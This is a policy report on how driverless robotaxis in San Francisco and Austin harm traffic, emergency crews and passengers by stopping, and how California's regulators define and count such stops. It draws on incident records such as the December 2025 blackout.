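# Counting and pricing the harm driverless vehicles cause by stopping

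## How driverless vehicles cause harm by stopping

A driverless vehicle is a car or truck with nobody at the wheel. An automated driving system, made up of sensors and software, steers and brakes it. The most familiar kind is the robotaxi, which carries passengers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and other American cities. Most of the record so far comes from two companies, Waymo, owned by Alphabet, and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that lost its California driverless permits in 2023 and has since left the robotaxi business.

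The usual measure of safety for driverless vehicles is crashes per mile, but they can also cause harm by stopping. An unplanned stop occurs when a driverless vehicle stands in a travel lane while traffic conditions require it to move. The stop can delay a bus, an ambulance or the vehicle's own passenger even if there is no crash.

### One stop and its effects

At 9:07 p.m. on 23 September 2022, five Cruise cars were stopped on Mission Street in San Francisco, just north of 29th Street. Two were in the southbound bus lane, two were in the lane beside it, and the fifth had crossed the double yellow line into the northbound lane. A bus driver can sometimes steer round one disabled car, but these five left no gap. Muni drivers also may not reverse without a supervisor present, according to Jalopnik's *Watch What Happens When A Self-Driving Car Clogs Up San Francisco Streets*. The blockage delayed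 the bus by at least 13 minutes and affected 45 riders on two routes.

The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs the Muni buses and trains, published those figures in *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023), a letter opposing Cruise's plan to expand across the city. The agency estimated that the same blockage would have held up about 100 riders on three routes during the day, and that knock-on delays at peak hours could have reached roughly 6,000 people. The 6,000 figure is a projection, equal to about a tenth of the lines' daily ridership.

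SFMTA mentioned no ambulance on Mission Street that evening, but a Waymo car did get in an ambulance's way in Austin, Texas. At about 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, the car was on its way to a passenger when it stopped across a street near a mass shooting, with an ambulance in front of it. According to CarPro, Waymo said the car had met a blocked road and begun a U-turn when it came upon the emergency vehicles. Accounts of the next few minutes conflict. The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian* reported that a police officer spoke to the company through the car's speakers to get it moved, CarPro reported that the officer climbed in and drove it away, and Futurism's *Immovable Object* reported that the ambulance driver gave up and reversed out to find another route. The waiting passenger said the blockage lasted "a couple of minutes". CleanTechnica's *Waymo Still Has A Problem Stopping For School Buses*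 (2026) called the affair "a little overblown", since the car moved after a few moments and another ambulance was just up the road.

It is easier to establish that such a stop makes work for a crew and takes firefighters away from the fire while they do it. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the usual sequence. Firefighters walk up to the car and try hand signals. If those fail, they try to reach the company through the car's exterior speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it out of the way.

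A stop may do the passenger little harm. Fortune (2025) reported that during San Francisco's blackout of December 2025, one Waymo rider in a stationary car spent about three minutes trying to reach an overwhelmed support line, then got out and walked the last couple of blocks home. A rider who cannot walk, or who is afraid to get out, does not have that option.

### Why the vehicle stops

Reports of unplanned stops point to four causes: uncertainty, a fault, lost communication and a wait for human help. They often combine.

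The software can be uncertain because it plans a path by predicting what everything around the car will do next. When it finds no path it can rate as safe, it holds the car still, sometimes in a scene that a human driver would understand immediately. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), a presentation by San Francisco's fire, police and transport officials, asked the companies to make their cars better at detecting caution tape, cones and wires. Activists found that year that placing a traffic cone on the hood immobilized the car, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

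Driverless vehicles also stop because of faults. Around the Fourth of July 2026, flat batteries stranded Waymo cars in a San Francisco traffic jam, according to BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed to the congestion. A car in working order can also stop when communication fails. *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive*, citing Wired, reports that nearly 60 Cruise cars lost contact with the company's servers on 28 June 2022. This was one of at least four such outages since May of that year, and the outages left cars unable to move for substantial periods.

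A car may also be waiting for a remote assistant, a person who advises it from a distance without steering or braking it. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), Waymo's driving system sends the assistant a specific request, receives digital guidance in reply, and does the driving itself. The length of the stop therefore depends on how soon an assistant is free and how quickly that person grasps the scene. Waymo told a hearing that a surge of requests slowed the replies during the December 2025 blackout, according to a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), the city's transport planning body. Procedure can also lengthen a stop. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), a machine-written summary that deserves some caution, reports that a car blocked crews for over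 three minutes at a fatal gas explosion while a remote dispatcher asked for an officer's identification.

Several of these causes can stop many cars at once because, unlike human drivers, the cars in a fleet share software, servers and a pool of assistants. In 15% of the cases the public reported to San Francisco in 2022, several Cruise cars had stopped together.

### The minimal risk condition

A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that an automated driving system is designed to reach when it cannot or should not continue the trip. Ideally the car stops at the kerb, but if it cannot get there, it may stop in the lane. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) now requires manufacturers to describe how their systems reach this condition, along with a separate strategy for bringing the car to a controlled stop when a failure prevents them from reaching it.

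A car with a failing sensor is less likely to hit someone when stopped than at 25 miles an hour. But "minimal" refers to the risk of continuing to drive, and a stopped car shifts some risk to other people. According to SFMTA, drivers behind it brake hard, change lanes abruptly or veer into bike lanes and crosswalks, and some hit the car in front. In September 2022, a Cruise car narrowly missed a light rail train at Carl and Cole streets, then stopped across both tracks for about seven minutes, affecting 140 riders. The agency argued that a human driver who had made the same mistake would probably have backed up and let the train pass. If so, most of the harm came in the minutes after the car stopped.

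The same caution can endanger passengers. In January 2026, a man punched the windows of a Waymo in San Francisco for roughly six minutes and screamed death threats at its three riders. The car stayed put until he had moved far enough away, according to Hoodline's *When Waymo's Safest Feature Becomes a Trap* (2026), which relayed reporting by The New York Times. A rule against driving while somebody stands close to the car normally protects pedestrians, but here it kept the car from taking its riders away from an attacker.

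Operators see the readiness to stop as a safety feature, and a system that stops when in doubt should hit fewer people than one that guesses. According to SFMTA, Cruise called its unplanned stops an appropriate and safe response. Operators also contend that most stops are short and resolve on their own. Waymo reported that even during the December 2025 blackout, 96% of its stops longer than two minutes ended with the car driving on without anyone having to retrieve it.

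That percentage is good evidence that the cars could recover, but weaker evidence that they recovered quickly, because a three-minute stop and a forty-minute stop both count as recoveries. The city had no access to the durations, which Waymo had filed as confidential. The stops in San Francisco's 2022 reports lasted from minutes to hours, but those reports came largely from people annoyed enough to call, so long stops are probably overrepresented. The claim that most stops are brief is plausible, but outsiders cannot yet check it. SFMTA also objected that a stop that averts a crash does not prove the car was driving safely if its own manoeuvre created the danger.

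### Four harms to count

The broadest measure is the obstruction minute, which is one minute of one vehicle blocking a lane, track, crossing or emergency access. If all five cars on Mission Street stood there for the 13 minutes that the bus lost, they produced 65 obstruction minutes. By design, the unit does not account for who was waiting, so unless weighted, a minute on an empty side street counts the same as a minute in front of a full bus.

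Delays to emergency responders need to be counted separately, because a few seconds can matter more than an hour of ordinary congestion. Nicholson and colleagues reminded regulators that a fire can double in size in one minute. By August 2023, their fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year. This total overstates the number of stops because it includes cars that drove into fire scenes as well as stops that blocked engines on the road or at the station door. It also omits any incident that a busy crew never wrote up.

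A passenger is stranded when the vehicle will not go on and their trip ends, or stalls for a long time, somewhere they did not choose. Obstruction minutes can miss this harm entirely, because a car that pulls in at the kerb blocks nobody but may still leave its rider miles from home at night.

A stop in an unsafe place is hazardous because of its location, however short it is. Of 92 incidents that people reported to San Francisco between late May and December 2022, 19% happened in intersections and 70% on the 12% of streets where most severe and fatal crashes occur. Busy streets have more witnesses, which must inflate those shares somewhat. Rail tracks are the clearest example of an unsafe place. SFMTA recorded at least three later incidents in which Cruise cars blocked rail vehicles for 9 to 18 minutes. A single stop can fall into several of these categories, as the one at Carl and Cole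 did.

### What a score made only of crashes leaves out

The federal vehicle regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report collisions. It does not require them to report unplanned stops, first-responder obstructions or even miles driven, as SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) pointed out. An example with two invented operators shows how this affects a ranking.

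| Over 10 million driverless miles | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Property-damage collisions | 8 | 10 |
| Collisions per million miles | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Unplanned stops over 2 minutes | 2,500 | 500 |
| Average length of those stops | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Obstruction minutes | 20,000 | 2,000 |

A has 20% fewer crashes per mile, but it blocks the street for ten times as long. A's engineers might even have achieved that crash rate by setting the software to stop at a lower level of doubt.

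The crash ranking is also uncertain. Chance alone would often produce a difference of eight collisions against ten, but not 2,500 stops against 500, even allowing for outages that stop dozens of cars together. The placeholder limits in SFCTA's framework would separate the two operators. Scaled to 10 million miles, its strictest stage allows about 13 property-damage collisions, and both operators are within that limit. It also allows 1,250 stops of more than two minutes, and A made twice that many.

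A had two fewer collisions than B but 18,000 more obstruction minutes. A is therefore the better operator only if avoiding one collision is worth more than 9,000 blocked minutes, or 150 hours, and B is better if it is worth less. Any ranking of the two depends on that judgment. Ranking them by crashes alone means giving blocked minutes no weight.

Pricing a harm means giving it a weight that somebody has to take into account, whether in money or in another form. A California driver who fails to yield to an emergency vehicle pays $490 and also gets a point on their licence, which is a non-monetary price. Cruise accepted another in August 2023, when it agreed with the DMV to halve its fleet after its cars had blocked emergency responders and frozen at intersections. The reason to set a price is that operators, in SFCTA's words, "may not fully internalize" the costs that poor performance imposes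 on other travellers.

### Who decides in the United States

NHTSA, which sets vehicle safety standards and investigates defects, had set no minimum standards for automated driving systems when SFCTA reviewed the rules in September 2025. It has since announced efforts to write some. On 8 July 2026 its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers that the agency had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. He rejected the defence that emergency scenes are rare edge cases, and he threatened enforcement (NHTSA (2026)).

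States decide whether a vehicle may drive itself. In California, the DMV issues permits for driverless vehicles. Until April 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, but new rules let it reduce a company's fleet, area or hours instead. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) separately licenses companies to carry passengers. It has collected data on stopped vehicles since January 2025, but as of September 2025 it had not set a performance standard.

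Cities run the streets, buses and fire engines but have the least say over driverless vehicles. San Francisco cannot grant or refuse permits, according to SFCTA's *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023), so it files comments with the state agencies that can. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported that Texas law largely prevents cities from regulating driverless vehicles, and that the state is introducing its own licensing and emergency-plan requirements. Waymo sent nobody when Austin officials met to discuss the blocked ambulance. The company told The Austin Chronicle that it had already answered the city's and state's questions and given them a confidential account of the event.

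## Deciding which stops to count

California has two official definitions of which unplanned stops count, one from the CPUC and one from the DMV, and San Francisco's planners at SFCTA have proposed a third. The definitions differ enough that a car blocking a lane for five minutes can appear in one count but not the other two.

### The definitions

CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) noted that the industry had no standard term for a car that gets stuck without crashing, and adopted "stoppage event". The term covers a car operating under a CPUC permit that has stopped for a minimum time and "cannot proceed without outside assistance". Companies must report each stop of two minutes or more individually. Stops of 30 seconds or more go into monthly fleet figures, filed each quarter. Assistance can come from a remote assistant, a technician,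 a firefighter or anyone else. The car need not be in a traffic lane, so one that has pulled in at the kerb counts if it needs help to leave. Companies running unpaid pilot rides are exempt in any quarter with 300 trips or fewer.

The DMV adopted its definition on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, whose definitions also cover commercial service, describes an immobilization as a stop in "an active travel lane" by a driverless car that is "not able to continue the dynamic driving task" (steering, braking and watching the road). The stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, either at the scene or remotely. There is no minimum duration, so a ten-second stop counts if a police officer has to drive the car. Even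 a forty-minute stop does not count if the car can continue driving itself with guidance from a remote assistant.

The count therefore depends heavily on whether the person helping from a distance is a remote assistant or a remote driver, who under the California DMV rules steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. Waymo uses remote assistants, so the definition covers few of its stops except those that end when someone gets into the driver's seat or the car is towed. Waymo's figures put those at about 4% of its stops longer than two minutes during the December 2025 blackout.

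California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* (2025) lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" among the ways an immobilization can end, but under the definition, a stop that ended that way would not usually count as an immobilization. Two companies could therefore read the form differently in good faith and file very different totals.

SFCTA's definitions are part of a proposed permitting framework and are not binding. Its *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025) defines an unplanned stop as one in which a car stays in a travel lane "when the conditions on the road require vehicle flow". SFCTA would count stops over 2 minutes and stops over 15 minutes, so a 20-minute stop would enter both totals. It would keep separate counts, with no minimum duration, of vehicle retrieval events, in which a person or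 tow truck has to fetch the car, and first-responder obstructions, which are any incidents in which first responders report that a car hindered their work.

SFCTA's test for an unplanned stop depends on how the stop affects traffic, while the two state agencies' tests depend on whether the car needed help. If a car hesitates for five minutes and then drives off unaided, it delays the people behind it by five minutes, but neither state agency's definition covers the stop.

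### What the companies and the city asked for

The argument over definitions began in May 2023, when CPUC staff proposed that companies report every minimal risk condition. CPUC said that Cruise, Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi developer, wanted to report only the stops that required someone to retrieve the car. They pointed out that the DMV requires cars to have a minimal risk condition and that reaching it does not always indicate a problem. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, their trade group, argued that the data had no bearing on safety. San Francisco, by contrast, suggested that reporting every call for remote assistance could be useful even if many calls were harmless, and it asked for one clear definition. The city's taxi workers wanted reports of erratic driving as well.

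The companies were right that the staff proposal was a poor measure of obstruction. A car can reach a minimal risk condition while delaying only its passenger, for example by parking out of traffic after a sensor fault. It can also wait in a lane for an assistant's reply and then continue its trip without ever reaching that condition. But the companies' alternative would have left out every stop that an assistant resolved remotely, however long it took.

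The CPUC settled between the two positions. At Waymo's suggestion, it changed "immobilization" in its 2024 draft to "stoppage event". But it refused Waymo's request to count only stops with a passenger on board, because an empty car that stops might leave someone waiting for a ride. Waymo and the trade group also warned that data on routine stops could mislead the public, a concern the CPUC called premature. San Francisco asked for reports on all earlier unplanned stops by driverless cars, but the CPUC required data only from January 2025. As a result, there is no official count for 2022 and 2023, when Cruise's cars were blocking buses and light rail.

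The companies did better at the DMV, where the 2026 definition is close to the retrieval test they had proposed to the CPUC three years earlier. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that, after comments on its draft, the department limited the term to driverless operation and clarified that remote driving counts as manual intervention. In a letter about the draft, SFMTA (2025) and San Francisco's police and fire departments welcomed the reporting of immobilizations. But they complained that companies must certify that emergency officials can reach their remote staff within 30 seconds without regularly reporting data on whether officials actually can.

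California legislators also struggled with the wording of AB 3061, a 2024 bill on reporting by driverless vehicle companies. An amended text on LegiScan replaced "unplanned stop" with "vehicle immobilization". A draft on LegiPlex defined this as a stop in an active lane when the car cannot continue driving "for a significant amount" of time. Because the definition didn't specify how long, each company would have had to choose its own threshold.

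### When the clock starts and ends

Suppose a car waits 50 seconds at a red light, fails to move on green, and stands for another 80 seconds until an assistant helps. Under the CPUC rule, the clock starts when the car stops, even if the stop was routine at first, so the stop lasts 130 seconds and needs an individual report. Under SFCTA's definition, only the 80 seconds when traffic required the car to move count, so the stop falls short of two minutes. SFCTA's reporting template does not resolve this difference, because it has one field for the stop's duration and no instruction about when to start measuring.

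The CPUC's starting point is easier to audit because a car's log records when its wheels stopped, whereas somebody may have to work out from video when the light changed or the queue ahead cleared. But the CPUC's total includes time when the car was delaying nobody. Recording both moments would solve this with little extra work, since the car's cameras normally capture the light.

The end of a stop also needs a careful definition. CPUC stops timing when the car "mobilizes", but elsewhere in the same decision it measures until the car continues its journey or leaves service. If any movement counts as mobilizing, a four-minute blockage by a car that creeps forward two metres each time before stopping again could be recorded as three short stops, none long enough for an individual report. The DMV form measures the time until a human driver takes over, in whole or part minutes, and has no separate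 rule for a car that is towed away.

All three definitions leave out an ordinary wait at a red light or in a queue, but they differ on passenger pick-up. The CPUC excludes it, although companies report separately when they pick up or drop off more than 18 inches from the kerb. The DMV's wording also excludes it, because the car is able to drive on. SFCTA's definition has no such exception and, read literally, covers a robotaxi that double-parks for three minutes while waiting for its rider. That may be right for a measure of obstruction, but it would mix software failures with double-parking, which is also common among human drivers.

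The CPUC's figures for the first and second quarters of 2025 are not directly comparable. In the first quarter, the CPUC had companies already in commercial service report every stop of two minutes or more, whether or not anyone assisted, to give them time to identify stops that needed help. The narrower definition took effect on 1 April. Reported stops per mile should therefore have fallen in the second quarter even if the cars behaved exactly as before, so a fall alone does not show that the cars improved.

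### Police orders and averted collisions

Some stops are appropriate, such as those an emergency official orders. Since July 2026, California DMV rules have required companies in commercial service to certify that their remote staff can hold a car still, move it as an emergency official directs, or let the official move it. Suppose an officer asks a company to hold a car at a cordon for ten minutes, and a remote assistant then releases it. The DMV would not count the stop, because nobody drove the car. SFCTA probably would not either, because traffic at a cordon is not supposed to flow. Under the CPUC's test, the car arguably could not proceed without outside assistance, so the company might have to report the stop as a stoppage event. The CPUC's exception for routine driving might apply, but the decision does not mention police orders.

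None of the three schemes has a field for an ordered stop, although a company could explain one in the DMV form's narrative box. Recording when the order began and ended, and subtracting only that time, would be better than exempting the whole stop. A car may obey an officer and then sit in the lane for another twenty minutes after the officer waves it on.

Stops that prevent a collision are easier to handle. A car that brakes for a child usually moves off within seconds, well before either two-minute threshold, and nobody has to come and drive it. The DMV collects certain braking events on a separate form. A harder case is a car that brakes for a good reason and then stays where it is. All three definitions can still count that stop. This seems right, because the braking prevented the crash, and the minutes the car stayed there afterward need a separate justification.

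Driverless vehicles sometimes have a good reason to stop, for instance when a person is lying beside the wheels. Readers of the data could recognise such cases only if the cause were recorded. CPUC wrote that its reports would help it monitor the causes of stoppage events, but the fields it listed cover the time, place, passengers and outcome of each stop, not the cause. Its staff can add fields without a new decision, and the cause would be a good one to add.

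### One fault that stops many cars

A single fault, like Cruise's server outage of June 2022, can stop dozens of cars at once. All three schemes record each car separately. This is correct for measuring harm, since 60 cars stopped on 60 streets hold up 60 sets of people, but it overstates how often the technology fails.

A company's cars might make 40 isolated stops in a year and 60 more during one server outage. That is 100 stops but only 41 separate failures. If the company fixes the server fault, its count may fall by 60% the following year even though its cars get stuck in everyday traffic as often as before. An analyst who treats the 100 stops as independent will also be too confident about the company's underlying rate.

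Only the DMV form has a code for multiple vehicles. Under the California DMV's instructions, it applies when several cars from the same manufacturer are immobilized at once and block a lane within 50 metres of each other. The code would cover a cluster like the five Cruise cars on Mission Street, provided that people had to drive them away. It would not cover an outage that scatters stopped cars across a city. If every car stopped by the same fault shared an incident number, a regulator could count both the stops and the faults. Without that number, analysts have to guess from the timestamps which stops had the same cause.

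### Coding the place and the people

Stops in different locations all count the same unless each record shows where the car stood. The table compares what the three schemes record about each stop.

| Recorded for each stop | CPUC (2 minutes or more) | DMV immobilization | SFCTA template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Start and end times | Minutes | Seconds |
| General traffic lane | Yes | No code; every case is in a travel lane | Yes |
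| Bus lane | Yes, and bus stops or a transit vehicle's path | No | Yes |
| Bike lane | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rail track | Within 7.5 feet of the rail | On the tracks | Any part of the car in a train's path |
| Crosswalk or kerb ramp | Yes | No | No |
| Intersection | In the decision's discussion, but not in its order | No | No |
| Emergency response | Fire station, crew's path or emergency scene | Vehicle or station; active scene | Any emergency vehicle obstructed |
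| Passenger aboard | Yes, and whether the ride was completed | No | No |
| Other cars stopped nearby | No | Yes, within 50 metres | No |
| How it ended | In-person or remote help, with staff dispatch and arrival times | Who or what moved the car | Whether someone drove or towed it away |

SFCTA's place codes record whether a stopped car blocks the general lane, bus lane, bike lane or rail track. For each one, the company enters 1 if any part of the car is in the way and 0 if not, so a car that straddles two lanes gets a 1 for both. A clerk can fill in the codes from a photograph, and a city can add them up without reading any narrative.

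For Mission Street, the template would give five rows, two with the bus lane marked and three with the general lane marked. It would not show that the five cars together left no gap, or how many bus riders were waiting. The coordinates could show that the cars were close together, or that a car had stopped in an intersection, which the template does not code.

Leaving out passengers is a more serious gap, because mapping cannot show whether anyone was aboard, and without that information a regulator cannot count stranded passengers. SFCTA may have left the field out because it designed its templates to be fully public and free of personal information. A yes-or-no answer would not name anybody, although someone who already knew about a trip might match it to a record by the exact time and place. A city could avoid this by publishing passenger figures only as monthly totals.

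Small differences in the wording of the rail codes can change which stops are counted. A train is wider than its track, so a car standing three feet from the rail can block a train without being on the tracks. The CPUC's 7.5-foot limit and SFCTA's reference to the path of a rail vehicle both cover that car, but the DMV's code for cars "on rail tracks" might not.

### Three stops under three schemes

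These invented cases involve driverless cars in passenger service.

| Invented stop | CPUC | DMV | SFCTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delivery truck.** A car waits 6 minutes in a bus lane behind a parked truck it could have passed, then goes round it unaided. | Not counted: it needed no assistance | Not counted: nobody had to drive it | Counted as an unplanned stop over 2 minutes, in a bus lane |
| **Kerb.** A car with a rider pulls in at the kerb and stays 25 minutes until a remote assistant gets it going. | Counted, with an individual report that includes the rider | Not counted: it was outside the travel lane and nobody drove it | Not counted: it was outside the travel lane |
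| **Ambulance.** A car blocks an ambulance for 70 seconds until a police officer drives it away. | Counted in fleet figures only | Counted, with the code for blocking an emergency vehicle | Counted as a retrieval and, if the crew reports it, a first-responder obstruction |

Each scheme counts one or two of these three stops, but no two schemes count the same set. Only SFCTA's counts the delivery truck case, though that car could have held up a full bus. Only the CPUC's counts the kerb case, which produces no obstruction minutes even though the rider lost nearly half an hour.

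The ambulance case is the most troubling for the CPUC's scheme, because the stop is too short for an individual report. It would appear in the fleet figures as one manual removal, with no location and no mention of an ambulance. The CPUC chose a two-minute threshold to catch the more disruptive stops without making companies report many minor ones. That threshold is reasonable for ordinary traffic but poor for emergencies, where even a short delay can be serious. Requiring an individual report for any stop that obstructs an emergency crew, whatever its length, would capture these cases and add few reports.

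The CPUC's list of fleet figures includes the average and median length of stops of 30 seconds or more and the percentage that ended in a manual removal, but not the total number of such stops. A reader would have to infer the total from the number of removals. For example, if 12 removals made up 3% of the stops, there were about 400. This estimate is unreliable when removals are rare and impossible in a month with none.

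SFCTA's definition comes closest of the three to measuring obstruction, because it depends on whether traffic needed the car to move. The CPUC's is better for identifying stranded passengers and has the most complete list of locations. The DMV's mainly measures how often people have to go and rescue a car. This is useful, but a low number of immobilizations is not evidence that a fleet rarely blocks the road.

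A regulator does not have to choose among the three counts if it collects the underlying records. It could calculate all of them from the time the car stopped, the time traffic could have moved, the type of help and the location. Companies would have to log more stops than they report now, but most of that information already exists in the car. Staff time goes mainly into writing narratives, which the regulator could require only for serious cases.

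### The federal crash record

The federal crash-reporting order does not cover unplanned stops, but a stop may still appear in the federal record if another vehicle hits the stationary car. The CPUC's form helps identify these cases because it requires the number of any federal crash report connected with a stop, along with the most serious injury alleged.

Even some of those crashes could go unreported to the federal government. In 2024, CPUC described the order as covering collisions in which the automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. If a car's system had shut down five minutes before somebody drove into it, the company might not have to file a federal report. The stop that led to the crash would then be on record only if a state had required the company to report it.

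## Measuring how long a stop lasts and whom it delays

To measure the harm a stop did, an analyst needs to know when it began, when it ended and whom it delayed. No single organisation records all three. The operator has a log of the car's movements, and the city has logs of its ambulances and buses. A driver stuck behind the car may leave no record except a call to 311, San Francisco's non-emergency line.

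### Who holds the records

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | What it usually misses | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle log | Operator | When and where the car stopped and moved, and what help it got | Who was waiting behind it | Mostly confidential, though regulators receive part of it |
| Fire or police report | Fire or police department | What the crew saw and had to do | Incidents that nobody wrote up | Some, through city filings and the press |
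| Dispatch record | City's 911 centre | When crews set out and arrived | Why a trip was slow | Extracts in city filings |
| Transit log | Transit agency | Which bus or train lost time, and how much | Delays that busy staff did not enter | Extracts in city filings |
| Hotline record | Dispatchers and operator | How long a caller waited | When the car moved | Extracts in city filings |
| Public report | City's 311 and 911 lines | Time, place and company | When the stop ended | Totals in city filings |
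| Passenger complaint | Operator's support staff | Whether a rider got stranded | Delays outside the car | None for the December 2025 blackout |

The vehicle log is the best source for how long a stop lasts because the car records its own movements automatically. It is also the hardest source for outsiders to get. At a California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) hearing in August 2023, San Francisco officials showed a slide of Cruise's answers to NHTSA with the company's response times blacked out. "Everything has been redacted," Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told the commissioners (CPUC, *Status Conference* transcript, 2023).

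Waymo said that day that it had counted 58 stops in the first half of 2023 and that retrieving the cars took about 10 minutes on average. The count included only stops that happened on trips for public riders and ended when somebody came to move the car. Emergency crews were present at four of them, which Waymo said did not necessarily mean that the car had impeded anyone. Julia Friedlander of SFMTA replied that the city had just reviewed a handful of worrying incidents with the companies, and that the companies had classed none of them as a retrieval or a minimal risk condition. If so, Waymo's count left those incidents out.

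Companies now report individual stops to the CPUC, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its reports. According to SFCTA, Waymo also stopped publishing its local trip numbers in 2025, so outsiders cannot calculate stops per trip even if they learn the number of stops. SFMTA has asked the CPUC to reject confidentiality claims for stops on public roads early, because ride-hailing companies have litigated similar claims for more than a decade. Waymo has a reasonable case for protecting its riders' details, but a weaker one for withholding the place and length of a stop, which any bystander could have observed.

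The city's own evidence is more accessible but less complete. On its web page *Report autonomous vehicle incidents*, the City and County of San Francisco asks the public for the time, place, company and people involved. Those details help match a report to a vehicle log but do not show when the car left. By August 2023 the city had received almost 600 reports of all kinds, which Nicholson and colleagues called "likely a fraction" of the true number.

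Reports rose from 24 in January 2023 to 87 in April, according to SFMTA's *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023). The rise is poor evidence that the average car was getting worse, because Waymo was expanding its driverless service in those months and more residents may have learned where to complain.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

The blackout is the best test of these records so far because the operator and the city both published figures for the same evening. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections, sometimes in the middle of them.

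Waymo first explained what had happened in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage produced a surge of requests and the assistants fell behind. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

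The company gave a fuller account to the CPUC on 30 January 2026. The table combines that filing, Waymo (2026), with San Francisco's records.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First traffic signals go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | First fire crew reaches the burning substation and meets a Waymo blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
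| About 3:00 p.m. | 911 dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline | SFMTA |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests to remote assistants far exceed the usual volume | Waymo |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports | SFMTA |

Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. The city's records show that crews and dispatchers were already dealing with stopped Waymos well before the surge at 5 p.m., but they do not disprove Waymo's claim, since the car at the substation may have stopped for another reason. Reports peaked after 5:55, which suggests that suspending the service did not quickly clear the streets, although some people may have reported stops late.

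Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark a district as blacked out, so that cars there send requests for help less often.

### How many vehicles stalled

Waymo did not release its numbers at first. At a CPUC conference on 9 January, its representative Jack Stoddard said that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company disclosed two figures but reserved its right to keep similar data confidential in future. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the blacked-out area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the CPUC's definition of a stoppage event.

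Politicians later repeated the second figure as if it counted vehicles. Lori Wilson, who chairs the California Assembly's transportation committee, spoke of "over a thousand AVs stalled for at least two minutes", according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026). Senator Dave Cortese's office put the number at "approximately 1,500 Waymo vehicles" in a press release, *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances*. Neither number can be right for the hours and area Waymo described, because only 829 of its vehicles were there. Stalls averaged about two per vehicle there, though some vehicles may have stalled more often and others not at all. Waymo has not said how many different cars stalled.

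The 1,593 stops are also an imperfect count of blockages. Waymo said that some had nothing to do with dark signals, that some cars were waiting in congestion or behind another stationary vehicle, and that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help. These are fair reasons to think the total is too high, but the count also omits stops shorter than two minutes, stops that ended without help, and any stops after 11 p.m. or on the following days, when outages continued.

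The missing durations matter more than any of this. The definition counts only stops of at least two minutes, so 1,593 stops add up to at least 3,186 minutes of standing time. If they averaged ten minutes, the total would be 15,930 minutes, and Waymo's disclosure is consistent with either total. About 4% of the stops, or no more than 64, ended in a retrieval, and some of those cars were parked out of the way.

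Adding up stop times could be misleading even with complete logs. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law and policy, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis that evening. If one car holds up three others for ten minutes, the logs may show four ten-minute stops, or 40 minutes of standing time, even though freeing the first car might end all four. An analyst needs the cars' positions to see that the stops share a cause.

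### Delays to crews and buses

San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA merged repeated calls about the same incident and left out complaints that gave no location. Reports mentioned several vehicles in about a quarter of the 42 incidents and emergency services in a fifth.

The city heard of fewer than three incidents for every 100 of Waymo's 1,593 stops. Many stops probably bothered nobody enough to call, but we can't tell from the records which stops were harmless and which were disruptive but went unreported. Dispatchers were busy that evening, handling 3,978 emergency calls instead of the usual 2,785, and transit controllers told the agency about more blockages than they had written down.

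Seven of the 42 incidents involved a Waymo blocking a Muni vehicle, and one Muni vehicle lost 41 minutes. To measure the harm to passengers, the agency would also need to know how many were aboard. It had that number for the five Cruise cars that stopped on Mission Street in 2022, which affected 45 riders. If each rider lost the full 13 minutes, the total was 585 minutes. The agency gave no passenger numbers for the blackout.

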